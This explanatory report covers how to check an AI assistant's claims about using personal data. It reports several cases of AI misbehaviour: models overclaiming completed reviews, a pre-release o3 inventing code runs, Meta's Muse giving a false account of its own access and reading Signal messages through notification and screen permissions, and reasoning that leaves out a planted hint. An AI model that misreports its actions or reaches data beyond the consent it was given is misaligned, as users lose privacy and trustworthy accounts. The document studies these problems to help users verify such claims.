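# Checking an AI assistant's claim that it used your data to improve your service

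## What a claim of improvement says

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Meta AI, is a software product that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. The company that runs the product (the provider) adds written instructions, stored notes about the user, an app, tools such as a connection to email, and the servers on which all this runs. In this report, "assistant" means the whole product, and most of what can change about it lies outside the model.

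Providers often change their assistants and commonly credit users' data for the result. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out. Sometimes such an explanation mentions data the user doesn't remember handing over. The user then worries about whether the improvement is real and how the company got the data, and usually has only the statement to go on.

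In a hypothetical case, a user occasionally pastes an email into an assistant and asks for a summary, but has never connected their mailbox or text messages to it. Below one summary, the assistant writes, "I've improved your email summaries by learning from your messages."

That sentence packs together five claims:

1. The provider collected certain data, the user's messages, with permission.
2. Something in the assistant changed.
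3. The data caused the change.
4. The change made the service better for this user.
5. The provider used the data for nothing else.

An AI assistant that claims it used your data to improve your service is asserting that the service changed, that your data caused the change, and that the change made the service better. It only implies that it had permission to use the data. It doesn't mention other uses, though many readers would take that silence as reassurance that there were none.

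Some of these claims can be true while others are false. The summaries may have changed only because the provider switched to a newer model that week. The messages may have shaped the summaries but made them shorter, so that they began to drop the deadlines this user cares about. Or the messages may have made the summaries better, while the provider also used the messages to choose advertisements. The only strict link is that messages the provider never had can't have caused anything. Otherwise, evidence for one claim does little to support the rest, and a user who likes the new summaries has learned nothing yet about how the provider got the data.

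Even the phrase "your messages" is ambiguous. It could mean the user's email, the texts on their phone, or only what they have typed and pasted into the assistant, which the provider already had.

### Who is speaking

What the sentence is worth depends on where it came from, and on a screen the possible origins can look identical.

The language model may have generated the claim, just as it generates the summaries. If so, the claim is a self-report, the assistant's own account of its actions, data or changes. A model works from its input: the conversation, its instructions, and any notes or documents the software has added. If the input includes the note "prefers short summaries", the model has some basis for mentioning a preference. It has no access to the provider's storage, to what the phone app uploads, or to a list of what went into its own training, unless someone adds a record of these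 to the input.

An assistant can misreport what it did even when its input includes a record of it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with logs of what they had opened. In 67.9% of runs the model skipped at least one file, and in 80.4% of those runs the report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The agents were reviewing documents and code, so the figures don't carry over to assistants describing their use of personal data. But accurate reporting ought to have been easier for these agents, because they had the evidence in their input.

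Such a claim is also weak evidence that anyone collected your data. A model can produce the phrase "learning from your messages" when nobody has collected anything, though an alarmed user may read it as a confession.

The sentence may instead be a fixed notice that a developer wrote in advance and the app displays when some condition holds, such as a new summary feature going live on an account. Its wording then reflects what the developers designed, which may not have worked on this account. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited their own companion chatbot, Lita, and found that two of its three memory layers had never carried out the step meant to build up knowledge over time.

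A company can consult its own records when it writes an announcement, so it is best placed to know what it collected and what it changed. But it also has a product to promote, and its announcements describe users as a group. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, compares versions from 2024, 2025 and 2026 on how well they carry context forward, follow preferences and stay current. OpenAI chose those goals and ran the comparison itself. Average results on such tests can improve even if one person's email summaries get worse.

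### How data can alter an assistant

"Learning" is the vaguest word in the invented sentence. A user's data can change an assistant's output in at least five ways, which differ in how long the effect lasts and whom it affects.

The simplest way an assistant can use your data to improve your service is within the current conversation. An email you paste becomes part of the model's input, and so does a correction such as "shorter, please". These change the next summary without changing the model. Other users see no difference, and the effect ends with the conversation unless the software saves something from it.

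Memory software stores notes about a user and adds them to the model's input later, without altering the model. Lita, for example, used a model with no extra training and adapted to each person through stored information such as a list of up to 100 facts per user. ChatGPT's first version of memory, from April 2024, relied mostly on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. Since April 2025, OpenAI has also run a background process that compiles memories from past chats, so the assistant can adapt to someone who never asked it to remember anything. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources of memory, and warns that the sources shown beneath a reply may not include every factor that shaped it.

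Retrieval means fetching material from a connected account when a request calls for it. According to Google's help page on connected apps, someone who has linked Gmail to Google Search can ask AI Mode, the conversational part of Search, for restaurants on an upcoming trip, and it may look up the hotel booking in their inbox. Unlike memory, which supplies a note prepared earlier, retrieval goes back to the original email. Disconnecting the account stops further retrieval, but OpenAI notes that in ChatGPT it does not delete conversations that already used the material. Both memory and retrieval personalise the service for one user.

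Instructions can change too. A user can write custom instructions, which affect only that user. The provider can rewrite the standing instructions included in everyone's conversations, for instance after noticing in usage data that people skip long summaries.

Training changes the model's internal numbers, so if a provider runs one model for everyone, training changes the service for everyone. One person's emails would usually be a tiny share of the training data. So if summaries suddenly suit one user's habits, a stored note or a retrieved email is a more likely explanation than training.

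People mix up personalisation and training in both directions. In November 2025, the security company Malwarebytes and the blogger Dave Jones interpreted wording about personalising the experience in Gmail's "smart features" setting to mean that Google was training AI on private email. Google called that inaccurate, TechSpot reported.

But a company that doesn't train models directly on your data may still train them on material derived from it. Google says that Search does not train models directly on a connected Gmail inbox. It does train them on the summaries and excerpts that Search produces from emails while answering questions, and where an email is brief or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". Google's *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) says that the company does not train its foundational models on personal emails and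 that Gemini in Gmail keeps no data after a task. These statements describe different products with access to the same inbox, which a reader has to notice to reconcile them.

Data from OpenAI's optional Computer History feature, which records the apps and websites a person uses, can reach training in a similar way. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI says it does not train on the recorded event files, but that a later chat may include memories made from them, along with some of the events. OpenAI may then train on that chat if the user's settings allow it.

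### What "covert" can mean

Covert collection means taking data without the user's knowing permission. The term covers four rather different situations, not just spying.

In the plainest case, the provider does not disclose the collection at all. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) compared the privacy policies of 20 chatbots with their network traffic. Three services, Chaton, SeaArt and Genspark, named some of the outside companies receiving data but left out Microsoft Clarity. This analytics tool was receiving conversation text in readable form, which users could not have learned from the policies.

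More often, the disclosure is somewhere in the terms. Google's privacy notice for Gemini Apps, updated in July 2026, lists "maintain and improve our services" among its purposes and extends those purposes to the AI models behind the services. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of leading developers' policies, found practices described with words like "may" and concluded that companies writing this way are training on chats unless they explicitly rule it out. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, European data protection authorities in 2013 listed "improving user experience" among purposes that are usually too vague without more detail.

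Some data-sharing settings are on by default. The provider discloses the practice and offers a switch, but the user has to know that the switch exists. *Is Google using your searches to train its AI?* (Min, 2026) describes a gradual change to Google Search that lets Google save uploaded images, files and recordings and use them to train models unless the user opts out. OpenAI's data sharing for consumer accounts is also on by default.

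Finally, a provider can reuse a permission that the user gave for something else. Someone connects Gmail to Search to get tailored answers, and the connection also lets Google train models that serve everyone. Google discloses this on its help page and advises people not to connect accounts holding material they wouldn't want used in training, but a person who clicked "Connect" to plan a weekend away may never have seen that page. Disconnecting Gmail later does not remove what has already passed into their Search history, which Google can keep using for training.

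Any of these could explain the invented case. The app might be uploading phone notifications without disclosing it, or the provider might also run the user's mailbox and have a sharing setting on by default. More innocently, "your messages" could mean the emails the user pasted in. Even then, the provider might have kept them for training, which the user may not have expected. Whether a default or a buried clause amounts to valid consent is a legal question, separate from whether the user knew.

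### Where the evidence lies

Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that users can check a chatbot's description of itself only against its behaviour or their own experience, not against its internal workings. Sorting the five claims by where their evidence is found shows that the evidence is unevenly distributed. An access request, which appears in the table, is a legal demand for the personal data a company holds on someone.

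| Claim | Where the evidence lies | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider collected the data with permission | Device: settings, app permissions, outgoing traffic. Provider's records: what arrived, and under which consent | The user can read the settings and, with some skill, watch the traffic. An access request may bring out part of the provider's records |
| Something changed | User's experience: summaries from before and after. Provider's records: versions of the model, instructions and memory | The user, if they kept old summaries; the provider |
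| The data caused the change | Provider's records: which data went into which note, reply or training run | The provider, and auditors it admits. The user sees fragments, such as a saved memory |
| The service got better for this user | User's experience: whether the summaries are accurate and useful | Mainly the user; the provider sees ratings and averages |
| The provider used the data for nothing else | Provider's records, and those of any company it shared the data with | The provider, and authorities with legal powers. The user sees at most a few traces |

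The user holds the better evidence on the benefit claim. The claim that the data had no other uses is the hardest for the user to check, because a single record could disprove it but not prove it. Those other uses can go well beyond training. Meta says it can use conversations with Meta AI to personalise content and advertising across its services, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*.

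A check on any of these claims can reach one of three verdicts, taken from Ikeda and Ishikawa's audit. A claim is supported when evidence other than the statement itself backs it up, and contradicted when the evidence is incompatible with it. Otherwise it is unresolved, and that verdict must always include the reason, because a user is in a very different position if nobody looked or the provider refused to show its logs than if a comparison was made but the result was too close to settle the question. A claim with two parts may need two verdicts. For example, the records might support the claim that the provider collected the messages but contradict the claim that it had permission.

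When the sentence appears, all five claims in the invented case are unresolved because nobody has checked anything yet. The user's recollection of never having connected a mailbox is some evidence, but it can't settle the matter, since people rarely remember a setting that was on from the start or a permission they granted to another feature two years ago.

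## Asking the assistant what it did

The easiest way to check a claim like "I've improved your email summaries by learning from your messages" is to ask the assistant which messages it used and how it got them. The answer will come within seconds and will probably sound reasonable, but it is another self-report, so it needs as much checking as the original claim.

### How a model answers "how did you know that?"

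If the user in the invented case asks the assistant what it did, the app adds the question to the model's input, the model generates a likely continuation, and the app displays the result. None of these steps checks the answer against what happened, unless the developers have added one that does.

An assistant can accurately describe what it did if its input contains a record of it. When the assistant uses a tool, such as one that searches a connected mailbox, the software usually adds the request and the result to the conversation. If the user asks about the search soon afterwards, the assistant can describe it from that record.

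If the input contains no record of what the assistant did, the model still produces an answer. Its training text included many explanations of how people know things, as well as documentation about syncing, notifications and connected accounts, so it can give a plausible one such as "I saw it in a notification". It can also answer "I don't know how I got that", but only some training encourages this.

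An assistant can also lose its record of an action before the user asks about it. An assistant that works in the background may read something in one run of the model, send the user an alert, and then answer questions about the alert in a second run whose input contains only the alert's text. The same can happen within a single chat. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025), of the research lab Transluce, pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning models discarded their working notes between turns, so a model asked how it had reached its last answer could no longer read the notes behind that answer.

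The provider's instructions can also mislead. If they describe what the product's features do, the model can repeat that description as though it were reporting what happened when a user asks about their phone's activity on Tuesday.

### The Muse dispute

A public dispute in September 2026 shows how little such an explanation can settle. Meta had just launched Muse, a personal agent (an assistant that carries out tasks on a person's devices and accounts with some independence). Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine *Inc.*, installed it on an iPhone and a Mac mini he keeps for testing agents.

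Aten was texting his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles, about the new iPhones when Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. Muse also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten wrote that he had never given Muse permission to read his messages and remembered refusing it, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*.

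He asked Muse how it knew. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Muse answered that the Mac app could read incoming notifications and had passed the context to the iPhone app. Muse added that it was not reading the messages themselves and had no access to chat histories.

Aten kept looking and found that message syncing "had been activated and synced to row 187,462 of my Messages database", as TechRadar quotes him. A row is one entry in the file where a Mac stores texts. The row number marks a position in that file, so it may not equal the number of messages copied, and Aten said he didn't know how many messages it represented. Even so, a sync that reached that position is hard to reconcile with an agent that only reads notifications as they arrive.

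Meta rejected both the accusation and Muse's explanation. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said the Messages connection is optional and can't read content unless the user turns on both Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that lets an app read protected files, and Muse's own Messages connector. David Singleton, a Meta executive, said these protections hold even if the app has a bug. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that he also said the agent's account of what happened was inaccurate. Aten maintains that Full Disk Access was off.

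The journalist and the company agree that the explanation was wrong but disagree about how. According to Aten, it understated Muse's access by mentioning notifications when the app was going through his message history. According to Meta, it described a way around the permissions that did not exist, which made a permitted feature sound like snooping. A user could not tell from the wording whether the explanation was falsely reassuring or falsely incriminating.

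In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026), an outside developer, tested part of Meta's argument by adding code to his own Mac app to try to read the Messages database. Like Muse, his app runs outside the "sandbox" that confines many Mac programs to their own files, but macOS still blocked the attempt. When his app instead tried to control Terminal, which might already have Full Disk Access, macOS displayed a prompt asking for permission. Reece thinks Aten would have noticed that prompt. He concluded that Muse's notification story was made up and that Meta was probably right about the permissions.

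Reece's test is good evidence that an ordinary app can't quietly open the file on a Mac set up like his. It is weaker evidence about Aten's Mac, which Reece couldn't inspect and which may have had different settings. Message text can also be found outside the database. Reuters later reported, in an investigation carried by The Straits Times (*Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*), that Muse could read messages in another app, Signal, through a Mac's accessibility and screenshot tools. That might explain how Muse got information about a conversation, but it wouldn't explain a row number.

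A forgotten permission would explain everything, and a machine used for trying out agents is a likely place to find one. But this is a guess, and it contradicts what Aten says about his settings. A record of which permissions were active when the sync began could settle the question, but Reece says that is very hard to reconstruct.

In the terms used for the invented case, Muse's explanation is contradicted, and the claim that it had permission is unresolved. Asking Muse again would not help, because the model that writes the replies does not make the decision about access. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can suggest an action, but a separate component called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. This is a sensible safety measure, but it means the model can reliably describe a permission only if the software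 includes Sentinel's decisions in the model's input.

Aten's better evidence was the first notification, in which Muse referred to a particular conversation moments after it took place. A model might guess that a technology columnist is discussing new iPhones in September, or that an editor wants copy by Monday, but making both guesses at that moment would be quite a coincidence. An assistant's output can show that it had some information even when its explanation of how it got the information is worthless.

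### Bank balances that may never have existed

The opposite error is possible too. A message can look like leaked private data when the model has invented it.

In November 2026, a Meta employee was using Muse for regular updates on tides and weather for fishing. One update ended with two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He told colleagues he had never discussed banking with Muse or shared an account with it. "I'm afraid it's sending other's bank info to me," he wrote, in one of more than two dozen internal posts that Reuters reviewed. The Straits Times reports that other employees had received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and products they hadn't ordered.

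Meta's spokesperson said that many of the messages employees had flagged as possible mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations (false material that a model presents as fact), and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not determine whether Muse was sending people other users' data or making it up.

An assistant might make up an update, such as one about the user's bank account, because its software instructs it to send something useful when its input contains nothing useful. A member of the Meta team behind Muse told colleagues that the agent appeared to be hallucinating because of built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions (Ma, 2026, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*). The team member said these hallucinations "bias towards the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security, and that some users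 had received updates on Bitcoin balances.

That explanation fits the fishing case, but that doesn't confirm it. Ma writes that the out-of-context messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" without saying who confirmed them or how, which goes further than Reuters' finding. Meta also has an obvious reason to prefer hallucination to a leak between accounts as the explanation. In late September, a member of the team had described a user's similar report as a temporary glitch that Meta resolved the same day, yet the fishing message came weeks later. Employees do use different versions of Muse from the public, so their experiences may not match what customers see.

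The exact figures don't show whether the balances were real. A model can generate $2,722.58 as easily as "about three thousand dollars", though readers tend to take the cents as a sign of a real account. The employee couldn't tell from what he saw whether the model had invented the balances, but Meta could find out by checking what was in the model's input when it wrote the message. If the input contained the balances, Meta would still need to find out whose they were. If it didn't, the model almost certainly invented them.

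Another employee received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal and called it "an extreme privacy violation". A colleague found that Muse could have seen the message through its permission to read notifications on Android phones. He said this permission was on by default, while Meta says users must grant it. The bank balances were just as unexpected, but they may not have come from any real data. A user's shock at a message is therefore poor evidence of how the assistant came to write it.

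### What controlled experiments have found

Outsiders have to argue about what happened in the Muse cases. Researchers can avoid this by building a test in which they know the true answer and comparing the model's account with it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether the reasoning that models write out before they answer mentions what influenced the answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a note attributing a particular answer to a Stanford professor. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

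One hint resembled covert collection fairly closely. It consisted of a statement that someone had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. Claude mentioned using this hint 41% of the time, and R1 19%. Reasoning that left out a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

Both models date from early 2025, and a quiz with planted hints is quite different from an agent on a phone. But the quiz was easier in one respect, because the hint was in the model's input, where the model could have cited it. A user who asks about data collection often wants to know about something that was never in the model's input.

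The Transluce researchers studied cases where models claimed to have done things they hadn't. They talked to a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and used automated agents to hold many more conversations with it. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, yet it often claimed to have run some. In one exchange it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers across. When users challenged such claims, the model frequently gave elaborate justifications. This looks a lot like Aten's exchange with Muse. In both, pressing for an explanation brought more detail but no new knowledge.

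Models can sometimes observe and report their own internal processes, but only to a limited extent. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the final digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the method taught at school, in which you add the ones and carry the one.

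Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models have a modest ability to introspect. He recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, inserted it into a model while it was working, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. The models almost never reported an injection when there hadn't been one, so this result is better than chance, but it is far too unreliable to settle a privacy complaint. Even perfect introspection would not show what the phone app had uploaded.

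Training seems to make models more honest in reporting on tasks they have done themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a test that asked models questions about charts after removing the images. The older o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, against 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI also estimated, from conversations representative of real use, that the share of deceptive responses fell from 4.8% with o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5's reasoning mode. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but the first test is simple enough for outsiders to repeat.

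In a later study, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to add a confession after each answer, listing the instructions it had been given and whether it had followed them. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the score for the main answer, so the model had no incentive to hide a shortcut. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke the rules and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. In many of those cases, the model seems not to have recognised that it had done anything wrong.

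The last finding shows the limit of this method for a user worried about their data. Training can make a model more likely to report what its input and its own work contain, but it cannot give the model a record that the software never supplied. Even when the software supplies a record, the model may not use it, as the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues showed.

### How far an answer should move you

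How strongly an assistant's claim of improvement counts as evidence depends on how much more often the assistant makes the claim when it is true than when it is false.

Suppose an assistant says "improved" 95% of the time when the service has improved and 80% of the time when it hasn't. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they fit a product designed to sound helpful. Suppose also that users start out thinking an improvement is as likely as not. Out of 200 such users, 100 have a better service, and 95 of them see the claim. Of the 100 whose service hasn't improved, 80 also see it. The claim is true for 95 of the 175 users who see it, or 54%, so seeing it raises the probability of an improvement from 50% to 54%.

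The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds. Multiply the odds before the statement by the ratio of the two rates, here 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. A ratio that close to 1 barely moves anyone, whatever they believed at the start:

| Belief in an improvement beforehand | After the claim, if the assistant makes it in 80% of false cases | After the claim, if the assistant makes it in 5% of false cases |
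|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 83% |
| 50% | 54% | 95% |
| 80% | 83% | 99% |

The last column describes an assistant that hardly ever claims an improvement that didn't happen. Its claim would be strong evidence, but it would be worded exactly like the other assistants' claims, so the user couldn't tell which kind of assistant wrote it. Testing how often such claims are false would make them more informative.

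If the boastful assistant made no claim of an improvement, that would be more informative than if it made one. It fails to claim an improvement in 5% of cases where there was one and 20% of cases where there wasn't, so a user who thought an improvement was 50% likely should lower that to 20% after seeing no claim.

Ten "yes" answers to the same question are still weak evidence, worth roughly as much as one. They come from the same model working from much the same input, so whatever produced the first "yes" probably produced the other nine. Someone who treated each answer as independent evidence would mistakenly raise their confidence in the claim from 50% to about 85%.

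Discovering that the provider concealed its data collection can lower trust in the claim of improvement only a little further, because the claim was already weak evidence. A provider caught taking messages has a motive to point to a benefit whether or not there was one. If that motive raises how often it claims an improvement when there was none from 80% to 95%, the likelihood ratio becomes 1, so the claim is no evidence either way and the user stays at 50%. The claim would count against an improvement only if the provider made it more often when it was false, which would be an odd policy even for a dishonest company. Discovering the concealment can even make another claim, that the messages changed the summaries, more plausible, because the user now knows the provider had the messages.

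Concealment is much stronger evidence against the claim that the provider used the data for nothing else. Suppose a user was 80% confident of that claim before the discovery, and providers with undisclosed uses are three times as likely as others to hide the collection. The user's confidence should then fall to about 57%. These figures are again invented, but the fall is large because hiding one thing is reasonable evidence of hiding another.

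A data flow that the privacy policy leaves out is a stronger reason to distrust the company than a disclosed setting that was on by default. A false explanation from the model, such as Muse's, isn't by itself evidence that the company concealed anything, since models produce false explanations without being told to. It is a reason to discount the same model's next explanation. Reece thinks Meta's privacy record is so poor that no technical evidence will reassure people. That fairly describes how trust works, but a bad record can't establish what happened on one Mac, and Reece himself still thinks Muse did not read the messages without permission.

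### Questions with checkable answers

An assistant's answers can still be useful as leads. Questions such as "Are you spying on me?" and "Did you really improve?" tend to produce reassurance that nobody can test. It is more useful to ask for a file name, a time or the name of a setting, which the user can look up outside the chat.

| Question | Where to check the answer |
|---|---|
| Which of my messages did you use? Give the sender, the date and the app. | Your own messages, and the text you have pasted into past chats |
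| What stored notes about me can you see now? Quote them. | The memory page in the assistant's settings |
| Which files or emails did you open for this summary, and at what time? | The sources shown beneath the reply, and any activity history the product offers |
| Which connected account or permission gave you access, and what is it called in the settings? | The assistant's list of connected apps, and the privacy settings on your phone or computer |
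| What changed in my summaries, and on what date? | Summaries you saved from before and after that date |

It helps to ask an open question that doesn't suggest an answer. "Did you read it in my notifications?" gives the model an explanation it can adopt, while "Where did this come from?" at least leaves it to produce its own. It also helps to save a screenshot of the original message and record the time and current permission settings before asking anything. Aten's case depended on what the settings had been at a particular moment, which is easy to record on the day but nearly impossible to recover a week later.

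It is safer not to paste more private text into the chat to make the point, because the company could then train on the messages the complaint is about. Meta, for example, uses people's interactions with Muse to train its models by default, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*.

A precise answer is easier to check but no more likely to be true. If the assistant in the invented case names three emails that the user pasted into the chat, those emails are a harmless explanation for the phrase "your messages", though they may still have been used for other purposes. If it correctly quotes a text message that the user never typed, pasted or shared, the provider's systems almost certainly received that text somehow, whatever the assistant says about how. If it names an email that doesn't exist, it made the answer up, and the user still doesn't know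 whether it had access to their messages.

"I don't have a record of that" is often the most accurate answer the assistant can give. Some products do keep records, though. Gear Live (2026) lists an audit log among Muse's features. When such a log exists, users can ask the assistant where to find it, then read the log itself instead of the assistant's summary.

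## Seeing what data leaves the device

An assistant can learn from messages on a phone or computer only if the operating system lets the app read them and, in most cases, the app sends them to the provider's servers. A user can check both steps without the provider's help. Checking the app's permissions in the settings takes a few minutes, while inspecting its network traffic takes an afternoon and some confidence with networks.

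| Check | What it can show | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| List the permissions the app holds | What the app is able to read | A few minutes in the settings |
| Read the operating system's access reports | Which kinds of data the app opened, and when | A few minutes, plus some days for the report to fill up |
| Watch which servers the app contacts | Who receives something, how much, and at what time | A monitoring tool, and patience with unfamiliar domain names |
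| Decrypt the traffic of a test account | What the app sends, often word for word | A spare device, an intercepting proxy and technical skill |

Doing them in that order makes sense because the results of each narrow down what to look for in the next. For example, if the assistant can read other apps' notifications, the user can text the phone and watch what the assistant's app does in the next few seconds.

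### Permissions that reach into other apps

Phones and computers prevent most apps from accessing each other's data. On a Mac, an app needs the user's consent before it opens files in places such as the Documents folder or iCloud Drive, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. A few permissions let an app bypass these restrictions, and personal agents often request them because they can do little without that access.

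On Android, notification access lets an app read other apps' notifications, including the sender and text of a message if the notification shows them. It is easily confused with the far more common permission to send notifications. Accessibility permission, meant for tools that help people with disabilities use a device, such as screen readers, lets an app read what other apps display and press their buttons. Screen recording lets an app capture images of whatever is on the screen, which software can turn into text. Full Disk Access, the Mac permission at issue in the Aten case, lets an app read the database of past texts and other protected files.

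None of these names refers to messages. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant can read their texts might look for an entry called "Messages", find it switched off and stop looking.

In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's texts. According to Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, this one feature needs Accessibility, Full Disk Access and AppleScript (a way for one app to send commands to another). OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads texts only when a request calls for them and keeps them on the Mac by default. macOS doesn't enforce either limit under Full Disk Access, so both depend on how OpenAI has built its app.

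If the user stores a ChatGPT conversation in the cloud, any texts ChatGPT read for that conversation are stored there too, and may inform ChatGPT's memories. In the hypothetical case, the user may have tried a similar feature and forgotten about it, which would be a fairly innocent explanation for "learning from your messages".

On Android, notification access is under Settings, Apps, Special access, according to GSMinfo's Russian-language guide, *ИИ-агент Meta прочитал переписку в Signal, к которой не имел доступа*. On a Mac, the permission lists are under Privacy & Security. In macOS 27.2, a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access" lets an app, among other things, "monitor your keyboard, track websites, record your screen, control any app on your Mac", according to Apple's description as relayed in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026).

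A permission list shows what an app can do today. It doesn't show whether the app has used a permission, or which permissions it held last month, which is what Aten and Meta disagree about. Security software may help establish which permissions an app held in the past. Since macOS 15.4, Apple has let such software trace a permission request to the app that made it, according to 9to5Mac, although the feature had flaws at first. This works only if the software was already running when the request appeared.

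### How Muse read Signal messages

In November 2026, Reuters tested what these permissions allow, starting from the Meta employee's post about an unexpected reminder of her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Reuters described the post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to reproduce what she had seen. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, an Apple laptop and an iPhone, The Straits Times reports.

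Meta offers a tool called Connector for linking apps to Muse. On two of the three devices, Muse got the messages without it:

| Device | What happened | Permission involved |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Muse took the message text from notifications | Notification access |
| Apple laptop | Muse read the messages from the screen | Accessibility, together with screenshot tools |
| iPhone | The request failed | None that worked |

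International Business Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out that Muse did not break Signal's encryption. Encryption protects a message between devices, but the recipient's device has to display it in readable form. Any software with permission to read the screen or notifications can then read the message.

Unlike the employee, the testers asked Muse to fetch the messages. Their tests show that Muse could access Signal messages, which makes the employee's account more believable, but they don't show how often Muse reads messages unasked. Meta says that each agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud, so text that Muse reads on a phone presumably goes there.

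Meta called the examples that Reuters had collected "isolated incidents" and maintained that users must grant Muse its permissions. Google said that Android users "must deliberately grant permissions" before an app can read notifications. Both statements can be true without addressing the complaint, because a person who allows notification access while setting up an agent probably has calendar alerts or deliveries in mind. They may never have considered that the permission also covers an encrypted chat with their sister. This is covert collection in which a provider reuses a permission given for something else.

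Signal responded within days, but its new protection doesn't cover the route Muse took on Android. According to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026), Signal now blocks screenshots by default on iOS 27. On Android, it turns on its "Screen security" setting when it detects an assistant reading the screen. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* notes that this does not stop an agent from reading notifications or searching files. Signal's option to leave the sender's name and message text out of notifications does more to keep agents from reading messages there.

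Mac users don't get the new protection because Apple doesn't provide the documented tools that Signal needs to block screenshots reliably. Signal suggests adding its app to a list of apps that Siri must ignore, but that list doesn't apply to Muse.

### Apple's permission change

Apple is tightening the Mac permissions that Muse used. macOS 27.3 splits "Device Control and Data Access" into two permissions. Accessibility is for assistive technology. System and App Protection Override is for tools that control other apps, and the user can choose which apps each tool may reach. For example, someone could give an agent access to Mail but not Messages.

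Reuters was premature, for most Mac users, in writing that the update "effectively closed the pathway" its testers had found. Apple introduced the controls on 16 November in a beta, a test version that people have to choose to install. macOS 27.3 was still in beta on 1 December, with the final release due later that month, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026).

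Apple has said that permissions users granted earlier will stay in effect after the update, so anyone who gave an agent broad access in September should review it by hand. Full Disk Access remains available, but with a clearer warning and a suggestion to share particular folders instead.

Some of the new controls will make checking easier. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* describes a menu bar indicator that appears while one app is controlling another, and an option to make an app ask every time. In the third beta, according to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*, the "+" button in the permission lists also shows apps that have recently asked for access, so users can see that an assistant asked even if they don't remember the prompt.

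### Access reports and server names

Phones can record some of what apps do with their permissions. On an iPhone, the App Privacy Report shows when each app used things like the contacts, photos or microphone over the past seven days, and which internet domains it contacted. It starts recording only when the user turns it on, so it helps to do that before there is anything to investigate. Android's Privacy Dashboard has a similar timeline for permissions such as location, camera and microphone.

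Android's dashboard doesn't list each notification that an app with notification access has read, so these reports can miss the kind of problem the Signal tests found. An assistant could read every incoming text while its dashboard entry stayed empty.

The next step is to see where the app sends data. The iPhone report includes domain names, and on a computer, a monitoring firewall such as Little Snitch for the Mac lists each app's connections. Some domains will belong to the provider, and others may belong to analytics companies, which developers use to record how people use their apps. A domain name doesn't show what the app sent, and nearly all apps encrypt their traffic. A connection to an analytics company could carry a crash report or the full text of a question.

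The timing and volume of uploads can still hint at what triggers them. Suppose the user doesn't touch the assistant for an hour while a friend sends ten texts at irregular times. If the app uploads a small burst of data within seconds of nine of them, and hardly anything in between, something is reacting to the texts. But the uploads might contain only a harmless signal such as "new notification", without the words of the texts.

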